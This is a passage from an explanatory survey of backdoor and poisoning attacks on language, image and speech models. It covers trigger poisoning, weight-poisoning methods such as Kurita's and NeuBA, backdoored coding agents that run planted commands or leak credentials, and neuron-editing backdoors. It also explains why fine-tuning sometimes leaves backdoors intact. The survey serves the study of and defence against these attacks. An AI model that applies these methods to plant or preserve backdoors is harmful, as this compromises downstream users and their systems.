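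The formula implies that poison without clean data always fails, but 50,000 poisoned lists alone were enough to backdoor a second model, Gemma-3-4b. The formula also doesn't explain why the effect depended on the training algorithm. Clarke and colleagues tested only small models, mostly with LoRA, and did not test pre-training.

### How the two results fit together

The same formula can produce both results. Once there is plenty of matching clean data, the last term in the denominator is close to 0 and

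$$L \approx \frac{n_p}{n_p + c},$$

which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. With $c = 9$ and 10 poisoned examples, the share is about 53 percent whether there are ten thousand clean examples or ten billion. Clarke and colleagues observed the steep part of the curve, where the model still lacked contrast, and Souly and colleagues probably observed the flat part.

Souly and colleagues' experiments fit this reading. A pre-training corpus contains billions of tokens of ordinary text without the trigger, and each gibberish document also began with an ordinary passage. Their fine-tuning datasets always paired the poisoned examples with an equal number of harmful questions that lacked the trigger and received a refusal. All their models therefore had good contrast between text with and without the trigger from the start. Clarke and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B needed at least about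 500 poisoned lists, even with 100,000 clean ones.

With few poisoned lists, Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data weakened the effect again once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. In Souly and colleagues' pre-training runs, however, the attack worked even though 250 poisoned documents spread over 260 billion tokens must have left nearly every batch without any poison. This is probably because a gibberish document shows the planted behaviour openly over hundreds of tokens, while a list of numbers carries only a faint trace of it.

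Adding clean data can remove the effect of poison that has no trigger, but it works less well when there is one. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of reckless financial advice, and 19 to 25 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were then harmful. Adding 30,000 ordinary examples reduced this to between 3.4 and 6.4 percent, about the same as the original model's 4.8 percent. When the bad advice always came with a particular instruction, the same clean data again removed the behaviour from prompts without that instruction, but 49 to 54 percent of answers to prompts with it were still harmful.

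These results are a problem for anyone who checks datasets one at a time. Clarke and colleagues also used examples of an assistant cheating on small tasks under an instruction that invites cheating. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7 percent of general questions under that instruction, up from 4.3 percent before training. The rate was 15.7 percent when the training data was one-fifth cheating examples and the rest honest answers. A developer who tested only the cheating examples would have had little reason to reject them.

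### Poisoning image models

The count matters in image models too, although how many examples an attack needs depends heavily on the training objective. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, trained CLIP-style models, which learn to match pictures with captions, on a dataset of 3 million pairs. To make a model mislabel one chosen picture, they added copies of it with captions that described something else. Three such pairs were enough in 40 percent of attempts, with 1,000 possible labels. A backdoor is harder to plant because the trigger has to work on any picture. With 300 pairs, or 0.01 percent of the data, it worked about half the time. Earlier attacks that left the labels correct had needed about 1 percent of the data to work on ordinary classifiers.

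Much of this efficiency comes from the captions, since the attacker writes them and training treats them as correct. Training on a false pair can move the picture's vector towards the caption's or the caption's towards the picture's, and only the first helps this attacker. Carlini and Terzis therefore paired the picture with many different captions, because moving one picture's vector is easier than moving the vectors of all the captions.

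They also found an early version of the count result. They measured a backdoor's strength by how similar the trigger makes the vectors of unrelated pictures. With 300 poisoned pairs, that strength did not change as the dataset grew from 50,000 pairs to 3 million. With 75, the backdoor kept its strength up to a million pairs and then weakened, so adding clean data can apparently still defeat an attack that has barely enough poison.

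Without captions, the attacker has less control. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) studied models that learn to give two altered versions of the same picture similar vectors. The attacker can only add the trigger to pictures of one category, such as geese, and hope that the model learns to treat it as a feature of geese. The researchers poisoned about 650 pictures this way, or 0.5 percent of the dataset, and then trained a classifier on top of each model using clean labelled pictures. They counted how many of roughly 5,000 test pictures the trigger moved into the attacker's category. For three methods of this type, the averages were 461, 830 and 1,442, compared with 13 to 23 for models without poison. For one of these methods, poisoning only 0.05 percent of the data, or about 65 pictures, had almost no effect.

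They used the same poison on a masked autoencoder, which learns by restoring missing patches of a picture. The average rose only from 13 to 82. Part of the difference may be because they fine-tuned the whole autoencoder but only trained a new layer on top of the other models.

Shen, He and colleagues (2022) also found, in *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling*, that masked training resisted this attack. The attack's success rate was only 2.8 percentage points above the baseline on one set of test pictures and 13.8 points above it on another. They suggest this is because training hides three-quarters of every picture, so a small trigger is usually hidden too and the model has few chances to associate it with anything. When they repeated the trigger across each picture, so that some copies usually remained visible, the success rate rose to 98.9 and 97.7 percent. An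 attacker who expects masking can therefore get around it by changing how the trigger is placed.

Even the results for unmasked training may not be robust. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) tested several published attacks on image-only models under the same conditions. Two, including Saha and colleagues' method, almost completely failed on a 100-category dataset, while a third still worked fairly well. None of these studies compares masked-token with next-token training on text, so they don't show whether an encoder such as BERT needs more poison than a chatbot's base model.

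### What poison does to ordinary performance

Poison can also make a model worse at ordinary text, which is a separate question from whether a trigger works. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this damage and tried to explain how it grows. They trained language models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters with different poison rates $\varepsilon$ and compared each with a clean model of the same design. The poison was either random characters or text that switched from English to French. If $P$ is a model's perplexity on clean text, the damage approximately follows a power law:

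$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

If poisoning raises the perplexity from 20 to 21, for example, $\Delta$ is 5 percent. The exponent $a$ determines how quickly the damage grows with the poison rate. Ten times as much poison causes 10 times the damage if $a$ is 1, 100 times if $a$ is 2, and about 3 times if $a$ is 0.5.

A simple argument suggests that $a$ should be 2. Take a model with one parameter $\theta$, and suppose that the loss is $\tfrac12\theta^2$ on clean text and $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ on poison. Clean training alone would give $\theta = 0$. Training on the mixture minimises

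$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\tfrac12\theta^2 + \varepsilon\,\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2,$$

and the minimum is at $\theta = \varepsilon$. The loss on clean text is then $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2$, so doubling the poison quadruples the damage. Poison moves the parameter in proportion to $\varepsilon$, but the clean loss is flat around its minimum, and a small move costs very little. Halder and colleagues prove that the same holds in general for smooth losses when training starts from a well-defined clean optimum.

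Their language models did not behave this way. The fitted exponents were generally not whole numbers, and they drifted during training and differed between sizes. In the smaller models the exponent began near 1 and fell, while in the larger ones it began near 1 and rose. Halder and colleagues attribute this to rare patterns in the data and to training that stops before the model has learned all of them. Longer training lets the model learn more of the rare clean patterns, but also gives the poison more influence. If the unlearned clean signal shrinks with training time $T$ as $T^{-\beta}$ and the influence of the poison grows as $T^{\gamma}$, the two balance at a training time that depends on the poison rate, and the damage at that point has the exponent

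$$a = \frac{2\beta}{\beta + \gamma}.$$

If $\beta$ is three times $\gamma$, for example, $a$ is 1.5.

Halder and colleagues solved a simplified regression model exactly and found that its exponent depends on the amount of data per dimension. For one setting of how common extreme values are, the exponent is 1 with ample data and 0.5 with scarce data. The connection to real language models is less secure, since it rests on assumptions about the shape of the loss that they support with measurements but do not prove.

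Halder and colleagues did not measure backdoor success, and they used higher poison rates than most studies of attacks. Their power law may not hold at very low rates, but it illustrates how little damage to expect there. If $C$ and $a$ were both 1, the 0.00016 percent of poison in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model would raise a perplexity of 20 to about 20.00003. No developer would notice that change, but the trigger reliably made that model write gibberish.

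## Backdoors in the weights of published models

An attacker who publishes a model has full control of the weights until release and doesn't need to get poisoned documents past a crawler or a filter. But if somebody downloads the weights, adds a layer and trains the whole model on data that the attacker may never see, the backdoor has to keep working after those changes.

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, write this as an optimisation problem. If $FT(\theta)$ is the model that the victim's fine-tuning makes from the weights $\theta$, the attacker wants

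$$\theta_P = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_P\big(FT(\theta)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_P$ is low when triggered inputs get the attacker's label. The attacker chooses $\theta$ but has no control over $FT$. The fine-tuned model must also still pass the victim's own tests.

### Poisoning BERT for a known task

Earlier attacks on base models had covered easier cases, such as a backdoor for a single input or a victim who leaves part of the model frozen. Kurita and colleagues gave the first full demonstration of a backdoor attack on BERT, with a victim who fine-tunes all the weights. They tried to make BERT-base classify negative film reviews as positive, toxic posts as harmless and spam as legitimate email. In some runs the attacker had the victim's fine-tuning data, and in others only a similar public dataset, such as long IMDb film reviews in place of the short SST-2 sentences.

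Their method penalises weight changes that the expected fine-tuning would undo, and sets each trigger word's initial vector to the average vector of words typical of the target label. They compared it with plain training on poisoned examples. In the results below, "flipped" is the percentage of triggered inputs whose predicted label changed to the attacker's. The clean score is accuracy for sentiment and macro F1 for the other tasks. Macro F1 penalises both missed and false detections and gives each label equal weight.

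| Task and the attacker's data | Plain method: flipped | Clean score | Their method: flipped | Clean score | Honest model's clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, actual data | 100 | 91.5 | 100 | 92.3 | 92.9 |
| Sentiment, IMDb | 14.5 | 83.1 | 100 | 92.2 | 92.9 |
| Sentiment, Yelp | 100 | 90.8 | 100 | 92.3 | 92.9 |
| Toxicity, posts from Twitter | 79.5 | 77.3 | 100 | 80.9 | 80.2 |
| Spam, actual data | 97.1 | 41.0 | 57.8 | 98.8 | 99.0 |
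| Spam, another collection | 97.3 | 41.0 | 60.5 | 68.8 | 99.0 |

The contrast is greatest with IMDb as the substitute, where the penalty alone raised the share of flipped labels from 14.5 to 99.8 percent and the clean accuracy from 83.1 to 92.7 percent. With reviews from Yelp or Amazon, even the plain method flipped every label and lowered accuracy by only one or two points. An attacker using the plain method would often have succeeded at this task, and the main advantage of the better method is that it didn't depend on a lucky choice of dataset.

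Spam classifiers were harder to backdoor. The plain method ruined the classifier, so no victim would accept it, and the better method flipped fewer than 60 percent of labels when it left the score on clean data intact. Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam emails contain so many strong signs of being spam that a few odd words can't outweigh them.

The attack's success also depended on the victim's fine-tuning settings. The results above are for the smallest step size in the range that BERT's developers used. With the largest, the attack on sentiment flipped 65 percent of labels instead of 100, even though the attacker had the actual data. When the victim also used smaller batches, it flipped 50 to 63 percent. These settings also lowered the unpoisoned model's accuracy, from 92.9 to 90.9 percent. A victim who chose them would be protected only by accident, since ordinary testing would not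 reveal that they weakened the attack.

Most of these experiments used rare words as triggers. In one test, Kurita and colleagues instead used the names of five technology companies. The attack still flipped every label, and the model kept 92 percent accuracy on clean inputs. A review classifier built on such a model would favour those companies whenever a customer mentioned them. The attacker would not have to submit any input to the product, which makes this backdoor similar in practice to a poisoned belief.

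### Backdoors that work for any task

Kurita and colleagues' attacker has to guess what the model will be used for. In 2021, several groups showed that a publisher could avoid this guess by planting a task-agnostic backdoor. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, describes one called NeuBA. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, by Shen, Ji and colleagues, describes a similar attack.

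Both attacks depend on how people add a classifier to an encoder. The classifier receives only a vector that represents the review, which in BERT is the final vector of the classification token. The attacker therefore ties the trigger to a vector instead of a label. In NeuBA, the publisher continues ordinary pre-training and adds a second loss, which is low when the encoder maps any text containing the trigger $\tau$ to a preset vector $v_\tau$. The ordinary loss keeps the encoder useful on text without the trigger.

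Suppose that this works perfectly and that fine-tuning doesn't undo it. Let $f$ be the encoder and $g$ whatever the victim has added on top. For every text $x$,

$$g\big(f(x \oplus \tau)\big) = g(v_\tau).$$

The text $x$ no longer appears on the right-hand side, so an angry review and a delighted one get the same label if both contain the trigger, whether $g$ is a single matrix or a deep network. The exceptions are systems that receive other information about the text, such as a program that finds names by processing each token's vector separately.

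The equation doesn't tell the attacker which label $g(v_\tau)$ will be. As an invented example, let the encoder's vectors have only two numbers. Positive reviews give $(1, 0)$, negative reviews give $(-1, 0)$, and the trigger gives $(0, 10)$. Let the classifier have a weight for each number, add up the products, and label the review positive if the sum is above zero. Two shops fine-tune the same model, starting their new layers from different random values:

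| | Weights after fine-tuning | Positive review | Negative review | Any review with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A | (4, 0.2) | 4, positive | −4, negative | 2, positive |
| Shop B | (4, −0.2) | 4, positive | −4, negative | −2, negative |

The two classifiers label honest reviews identically but give triggered reviews opposite labels. During fine-tuning, each honest review changes the weights by a multiple of its own vector, whose second entry is zero. The second weight therefore keeps its random starting value, which determines the label of triggered reviews. In a real model, the honest vectors overlap somewhat with $v_\tau$, so the fine-tuning data also has some influence on that label, but the publisher doesn't know that data either.

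When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same poisoned BERT with different random seeds, the same trigger led to different labels, usually with a success rate near 100 percent for the label it produced. They planted six triggers with vectors far apart to make it likely that each label would have at least one. If each trigger were equally likely to produce either of two labels, the chance that at least one of the six would produce "positive" is $1 - (1/2)^6$, or about 98 percent. The attacker would then have to try the triggers on the fine-tuned model to find out which one did. If a task had more labels than triggers, some labels would have no trigger.

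NeuBA's triggers made a fine-tuned BERT label film reviews "negative" in 100 percent of cases and "positive" in 93 percent. Clean accuracy was 93.2 percent, compared with 93.6 percent for a model without the backdoor. With RoBERTa, the lowest rate for any label in three text tasks was 96.7 percent. With two image models, all the rates were 100 percent. These are best-case figures, because Zhang and colleagues report the highest success rate for each label among fine-tuning runs, while an attacker facing one victim gets only one run. Still, the backdoor clearly did more than exploit a model's ordinary weaknesses, since an attack that searched an unaltered base model for misleading words reached at most 30.4 percent on the text tasks.

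NeuBA also made BERT classify 99.2 percent of spam as legitimate, on the same email collection where Kurita and colleagues' method reached 57.8 percent. The two experiments differ in several ways, but a likely reason for the gap is that NeuBA's trigger replaces the whole vector, so the rest of the email never reaches the classifier. Kurita and colleagues' trigger only adds evidence of legitimacy, which has to outweigh the rest of the spam email.

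BadPre, which Kangjie Chen, Yuxian Meng and colleagues published in 2021, corrupts the answers in masked-token prediction instead. When a text contains the trigger, the attacker replaces the hidden words the model should predict with random ones. Context doesn't help predict random words, so the model does best on these texts by ignoring their content, and its vectors for them are of little use to any layer built on top. The attacker can't choose which label a classifier gives, but can make it fail on chosen inputs, which would be enough to get past a filter that blocks texts based on their meaning.

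For images, Jinyuan Jia, Yupei Liu and Neil Gong's *BadEncoder* (2021) restores the attacker's ability to choose the label. The attacker, who publishes the encoder, picks a reference picture, such as one of a particular road sign, and trains the encoder to give any picture with the trigger a similar vector. A classifier that uses the encoder and has learned to recognise that sign will then label any picture with the trigger as that sign. However, the attacker must again guess a category that the product will have to recognise.

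| Attack | Effect of the trigger | What the publisher must know | Can the publisher choose the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurita and colleagues | Pushes a text towards one label | The task and a similar dataset | Yes |
| NeuBA, and Shen, Ji and colleagues | Replaces a text's vector with a fixed one | Nothing about the task | No, only find out by testing |
| BadPre | Makes a text's vectors uninformative | Nothing about the task | No, only cause errors |
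| BadEncoder | Makes a picture's vector resemble another picture's | A category in the finished product | Yes |

### Side effects on other tasks

A backdoor meant for one task can disturb other tasks. *The Ripple Effect* (Rui Zhang, Yun Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured this with four base models and 16 text-classification datasets. The researchers planted backdoors for particular tasks, then fine-tuned the models for unrelated ones. The trigger commonly skewed the models' answers on the unrelated tasks too.

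Suppose an office takes the poisoned base model behind the shop's classifier and fine-tunes it to sort emails among four departments. The publisher linked the odd word to praise, which is irrelevant to sorting these emails. But the word still shifts the email's vector, so nearly every email that contains it might go to the same department. The attacker gains nothing from this, and an employee who looks into the misdirected emails may notice that they share the word.

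This works against an attacker who wants to reach many products through one model. Suppose products built on a base model process a billion texts a day in total, and one text in 100,000 contains the trigger by chance. That makes 10,000 strange results a day, and a NeuBA-style backdoor affects nearly all of these products because it doesn't depend on the task. But each result looks like an ordinary mistake, and the people who see them work for different companies. *The Ripple Effect* also found that a publisher can reduce the side effects by training on several other tasks while planting the backdoor, so a model that behaves well on unrelated tasks isn't necessarily clean.

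Someone who suspects a backdoor can also search for its trigger. Kurita and colleagues added each word in the vocabulary, one at a time, to a sample of texts and compared how often each one flipped the label with how common the word is. Their triggers for sentiment and toxicity stood out as rare words with unusually high flip rates. The spam triggers were harder to pick out because that attack was weaker. The check would miss a trigger made of several words, and it requires a finished classifier, so the publisher of a base model can't be expected to run it for everyone.

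### Models that run commands

Many people now use language models as coding agents, which read a project's files, write code and run commands on the user's computer. A backdoor can make such an agent take an action, whereas a backdoored classifier can only give a wrong label. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a November report from Microsoft's security researchers, that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to remote code execution, in which an outsider runs commands on the victim's machine.

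The trigger is also easier to deliver. In the shop's case, somebody has to write a review with the odd word in it, but a coding agent reads whatever is in the project, including files that strangers wrote. *Kerkoporta* (2026) tests this by placing the trigger in five widely used open-source projects, where the agent comes across it while doing a harmless task. The researchers ran their backdoored agents in Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source Pi, three programs that connect models to files and commands.

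They needed different measures from those used for classifiers. Their main one, the emit rate, is the share of triggered trials in which the model issues the planted command, whether or not the command works. It can overstate how often a victim would suffer harm, because a model may react to the trigger but write the command wrongly, and the attack then fails. A false-trigger rate measures how often the model issues the command without the trigger. A false trigger is worse for an attacker than a classifier's occasional wrong label, since a user can see the unexplained command in the agent's log.

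Some triggers don't require anyone to plant text. *Poison with Style* describes code-writing models that respond to the way code is formatted, which many programmers leave to an automatic tool. The poisoned models wrote insecure code 95 percent of the time when given code in the chosen style, and behaved almost normally otherwise. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, the security company AISLE describes using another such trigger, the codebase a file comes from. Even a thorough test on code from other codebases would not reveal this backdoor.

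A publisher may not even need to train the model to give it a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (November 2026) reported that editing fewer than ten neurons could plant a backdoor in a capable agent model. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes a method of this kind. A neuron is a small unit inside a layer that adds to the model's internal vectors when it is active. The method reprograms a few dormant neurons, which stay close to zero on nearly all inputs, so that each one pushes the model towards one token of the planted output when the trigger is present. An output of eight tokens takes about eight neurons. This limits the attacker to short outputs, but a command of a few tokens can do serious damage. Ordinary answers hardly change, because the edited neurons contributed almost nothing to them before and remain largely inactive.

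Such an edit takes no poisoned data and no training run, so an employee with access to a company's own models could make it after the company had finished testing them. But the edits leave unusual weights behind. *Lazare, veni foras* reports that detectors built by AI agents flagged 91.4 percent of edited models without the original for comparison, and wrongly flagged 9.7 percent of the others. If ten models in a collection of 1,000 had such a backdoor, these detectors would flag about nine of them along with 96 clean ones. The detectors are therefore useful for choosing which models to examine more closely, but a flag alone isn't enough reason to delete a model.

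### What a backdoor costs

*This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that a security researcher poisoned an open-weight model in July 2026, in about an hour and for under $100. *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (TechNews, 2026) identifies the researcher as Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep. According to the French report *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, the backdoor could allow remote code execution or data theft.

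In October 2026, *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, by the security company ProjectDiscovery, described a similar experiment with a backdoored 7-billion-parameter model running in Codex. When the trigger phrase appeared, the model sent the project's passwords and access keys to an outsider. The attacker's costs are low because someone else has already paid for pre-training, and the attack may not need much data either. AISLE cites a 2025 study in which about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000 were enough to plant a working backdoor in a code model.

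These attackers also have an easier task than the one Kurita and colleagues studied. ProjectDiscovery ran its model as a user would after downloading it, with no further training, so the backdoor did not have to survive fine-tuning. Low cost in this setting is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor in a base model would be equally cheap if many companies went on to fine-tune it.

Many people run modified models without training them further. ProjectDiscovery gives the example of "abliterated" models, which have been modified to remove the tendency to refuse requests. The usual method finds the direction in the model's internal vectors that corresponds to refusing and subtracts it from the weights. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counts more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names. Individuals uploaded most of them, and users have downloaded some of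 them millions of times.

Abliteration changes a model's weights, so a user who compares an abliterated model with the original will find differences whether or not the uploader also planted a backdoor. The user would then have to work out what each difference does. The same applies to any fine-tuned or merged model. LoRA adapters, which are small add-on files, can also carry backdoors. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites earlier research on how these backdoors can spread when people merge adapters into other models and upload the results. Someone who uploads a backdoored model may therefore not know that it has a backdoor.

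### Malicious files and malicious weights

Backdoors in weights are easy to confuse with ordinary malware in model files. Some older file formats, such as Python's pickle, can carry malware because they can contain program code as well as numbers. The weights in an infected file may have nothing wrong with them.

| | Malicious code in a model file | Backdoor in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | When somebody loads the file | When the trigger appears in use |
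| What does the harm | Code hidden in the file | The model's output, or commands that an agent runs |
| Effect of a file format that stores only numbers | Removes this route | None |
| Effect of a file scanner | Can find known kinds of code | None |
| Found on public model sites | Yes | No public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models as of July 2026 |

Researchers at the security company JFrog found pickle files containing malicious code on public model sites in 2024, according to *Model-as-a-Trojan*. The industry responded with scanners and safetensors, a format that cannot carry such code. *Model-as-a-Trojan* argues that no scanner could detect a backdoor in the weights before the trigger appears. The detectors in *Lazare, veni foras* are a counterexample, at least for backdoors made by editing a few neurons.

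All the cases of backdoored weights in this section are demonstrations by researchers or security companies. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) states that there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. That claim covers only widely used models, so it has little bearing on the thousands that individuals upload. Semgrep also argues that nobody can yet detect such tampering reliably, which makes the lack of known cases less reassuring than it would be for malicious files.

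The difference may also simply reflect how much attackers gain. Code in a model file runs as soon as the victim loads the file, while a backdoor in a sentiment classifier gives a criminal very little to sell. A backdoor in a coding agent is worth more, because the agent may have access to passwords and can run commands. So the lack of known attacks from the years when most models could only produce labels or text is a poor guide to how often attackers will try to backdoor agents.

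## Why fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place, and when it erases one

Fine-tuning changes a downloaded model's weights, which sometimes removes a backdoor the publisher planted. But Kurita and colleagues' backdoors survived full fine-tuning of BERT at ordinary settings, partly because a gradient step changes only the weights that the training data uses.

### The effect of one step

Let $L_b$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when triggered inputs get the attacker's output, and let $L_c$ be the loss on the clean fine-tuning data. If the weights change by a small amount $\delta$, the backdoor loss changes by about $\nabla L_b \cdot \delta$. This is the slope for each weight times the distance that weight moved, added up over all the weights. A fine-tuning step of size $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta \nabla L_c$, so

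$$L_b(\theta - \eta \nabla L_c) - L_b(\theta) \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_b \cdot \nabla L_c .$$

Kurita and colleagues used this formula to explain why fine-tuning can undo poisoning. Its last term is an inner product, which multiplies the two slopes for each weight and adds up the results. If the sum is negative, clean training raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor, but if it is positive, clean training strengthens the backdoor even though the data contains no poison.

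When the clean data never contains the trigger, the product can be close to zero because, as in the earlier example with one weight, weights that act only on the trigger have a clean slope of zero. If $b_i$ and $c_i$ are the backdoor slope and the clean slope for weight $i$, then

$$\nabla L_b \cdot \nabla L_c = \sum_{\text{shared}} b_i c_i \;+ \sum_{\text{trigger only}} b_i \times 0 .$$

The clearest example of trigger-only weights is the trigger token's embedding, the list of numbers a model looks up when it reads that token. BERT-base stores 768 numbers for each token in its vocabulary. On a batch of reviews without the trigger, the loss has zero slope with respect to all 768 of the trigger's numbers, so they stay as the publisher set them. That leaves only the sum over shared weights, which is small if the backdoor and the clean task mostly use different weights.

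### A model with two weights

A made-up classifier for the shop's reviews illustrates both parts of the sum. Let $x$ be 1 for a review full of praise and −1 for a complaint, and let $v$ be 1 if the review contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The score is $w_1 x + w_2 v$, and the probability of "positive" is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$. For a review with label $y$ (1 for positive, 0 for negative), the slope of the loss is $(p-y)x$ with respect to $w_1$ and $(p-y)v$ with respect to $w_2$.

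The publisher releases the model with $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 8$. The shop fine-tunes it on clean reviews, half of them positive, with a step size of 0.1.

| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Probability of "positive" for a complaint | The same complaint with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1 | 8 | 27% | 99.9% |
| After 1,875 steps, the length of the shop's run | 5.2 | 8 | 0.5% | 94% |
| After about 30,000 steps | 8 | 8 | 0.03% | 50% |

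The clean reviews all have $v = 0$, so fine-tuning never changes $w_2$. The backdoor still weakens, because $w_1$ is shared and its growth gives the complaint more influence on the score. At the start, the clean slope for $w_1$ is −0.27 and the backdoor slope is 0.0009, so their product is negative but tiny, about −0.0002. The backdoor slope is small because the published model already gives the attacker's label a probability close to 1.

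A weaker backdoor would look nearly the same at release. With $w_2 = 5$, the published model gives the triggered complaint a 98 percent probability of being positive, but this probability falls to 50 percent after about 1,500 steps, before the shop finishes training.

Fine-tuning weakens the backdoor much faster when the clean data contains the trigger. Suppose $w_2$ is 8 again, and one clean review in a hundred is a correctly labelled complaint that includes the trigger. These reviews push $w_2$ down and $w_1$ up, and the triggered complaint reaches 50 percent after roughly 2,000 steps instead of 30,000.

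### The same argument in real models

In large models, the shared weights matter more than the argument about rare triggers suggests. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, that made them issue a harmful command when triggered. After 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on clean records of solved programming tasks, the attack success rate fell from 100 percent to 8, 20 and 7 percent.

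Before this fine-tuning, they had measured how far the gradient on similar clean data pointed along the backdoor gradient. For the three models, the values were −0.121, −0.079 and −0.135, from which the formula correctly predicted that the backdoors would weaken. The backdoor weakened least in the model whose value was closest to zero, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

Zhan and colleagues also made versions of the 7-billion-parameter model that differed mainly in how much probability they assigned to the planted command when the trigger was present. After the same fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 23 percent for the weakest versions and up to 95 percent for the strongest. This matches the effect of $w_2$ in the toy model, but the versions were only roughly alike in other respects, so other differences may have contributed.

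A result in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) fits the formula less well. For a simple backdoor in a model with half a billion parameters, the paper reports a similarity of 0.20 between the backdoor gradient and the clean gradient, on a scale from −1 to 1. Although this value is positive, the paper treats it as a sign of conflict because it is low. By the formula, a positive value means the first steps of clean training should have strengthened the backdoor, but its success rate fell from 100 to 70 percent.

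One possible reason is that Cui and colleagues measured the gradients at the vectors leaving the model's last layer, which can give a different answer from gradients at the weights. Another is that the formula leaves out a term that grows with the square of the step size:

$$\tfrac12\, \eta^2\, g^{\top} H g ,$$

where $g$ is the clean gradient and $H$ describes how the backdoor loss curves around the current weights. A well-planted backdoor has a loss close to its minimum. There the slopes are nearly zero, and a move in almost any direction that affects the backdoor makes it worse. Thousands of steps can therefore wear a backdoor down even if none of them pushes directly against it. The gradients also change as training goes on, so a measurement taken at the start can't predict the result of a whole run.

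### Which layers change

If changes to shared weights weaken the backdoor, it matters which layers change. Li, Song and colleagues (2021) studied this in BERT in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*. They took a model with a backdoor at every depth, fine-tuned it on clean film reviews, and read a prediction from the classification token's vector at each layer. The backdoor had weakened only in the top few layers. By contrast, in models poisoned with Kurita and colleagues' penalty method, the lower layers barely reacted to the trigger, so the backdoor was mostly in the layers where fine-tuning weakens it.

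Li and colleagues conclude from the model's vectors and predictions that fine-tuning mainly shifts the top layers. Later measurements of the weights support this. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured how far fine-tuning moved the attention weights, which control how tokens draw on one another, in each layer of a 13-billion-parameter model. The distance was about 0.05 in the early layers and over 0.10 in the last. They suggest that the training signal is strongest at the output and weakens as it passes back through the layers.

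A factor of two is a modest difference, and the early layers still changed. The change in the model's internal vectors was more concentrated in the later layers. Zhao and colleagues compared these vectors before and after fine-tuning in a 32-billion-parameter model, using a similarity score that is 1 when their overall arrangement is the same. The score stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 in the final layer.

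But high similarity can hide changes that matter. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, also found that a model's vectors looked almost the same after fine-tuning. Chopra then analyzed them with a sparse autoencoder, which describes each vector as a combination of a few features from a large set, and found that these features had changed significantly. A backdoor may depend on only a few features, so an overall similarity score of 0.98 is weak evidence that it is intact.

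The size of a weight change is also a poor measure of its importance. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) likewise found that weights change more towards the upper layers, but changes in the middle layers correlated most strongly with improvements in performance.

Fine-tuning does change the early weights when the new text is unlike the text used in pre-training. *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025) reports that training a model on Tibetan changed the token vectors and the output layer more than the layers between them. Fine-tuning on English film reviews requires little change to the token vectors, while a new language changes what many of them have to represent. An attacker who hides a backdoor in early layers therefore relies on the victim to fine-tune on familiar kinds of text.

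### Frozen parts and LoRA

A developer can also choose which weights to train. If they freeze the base model and train a new layer on top, anything the publisher planted in the base model remains, because training doesn't change the frozen weights. Whether the product misbehaves then depends on how the new layer responds to the base model's output.

Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, tested this in a speech model with three parts. An audio encoder turns sound into vectors, and a small connector converts these for a language model, which writes the answer. In separate runs, the researchers poisoned the whole system so that a short sound made it label the speaker as angry or write a fixed false transcript. They then froze one poisoned part and trained the other two on clean data.

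| Part kept from the poisoned model | Emotion backdoor | Transcription backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| All three, before clean training | 93.7% | 99.2% |
| Encoder | 63.5% | 0% |
| Connector | 19.1% | 0% |
| Language model | 17.2% | 0% |

The emotion backdoor survived to a large extent only with the poisoned encoder. The two lower figures may not mean that the backdoor survived at all, since a model picking among the six emotions at random would choose anger about 17 percent of the time.

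The transcription backdoor stopped working even though the poisoned encoder was frozen. The trigger still shifted the encoder's vectors sharply, but the connector, which was trained on clean data, turned the shifted vectors into nearly the same output as the originals. For emotion, the connector removed only part of the shift. Backdoors that changed the speaker's apparent age or gender also failed when the poisoned encoder was frozen.

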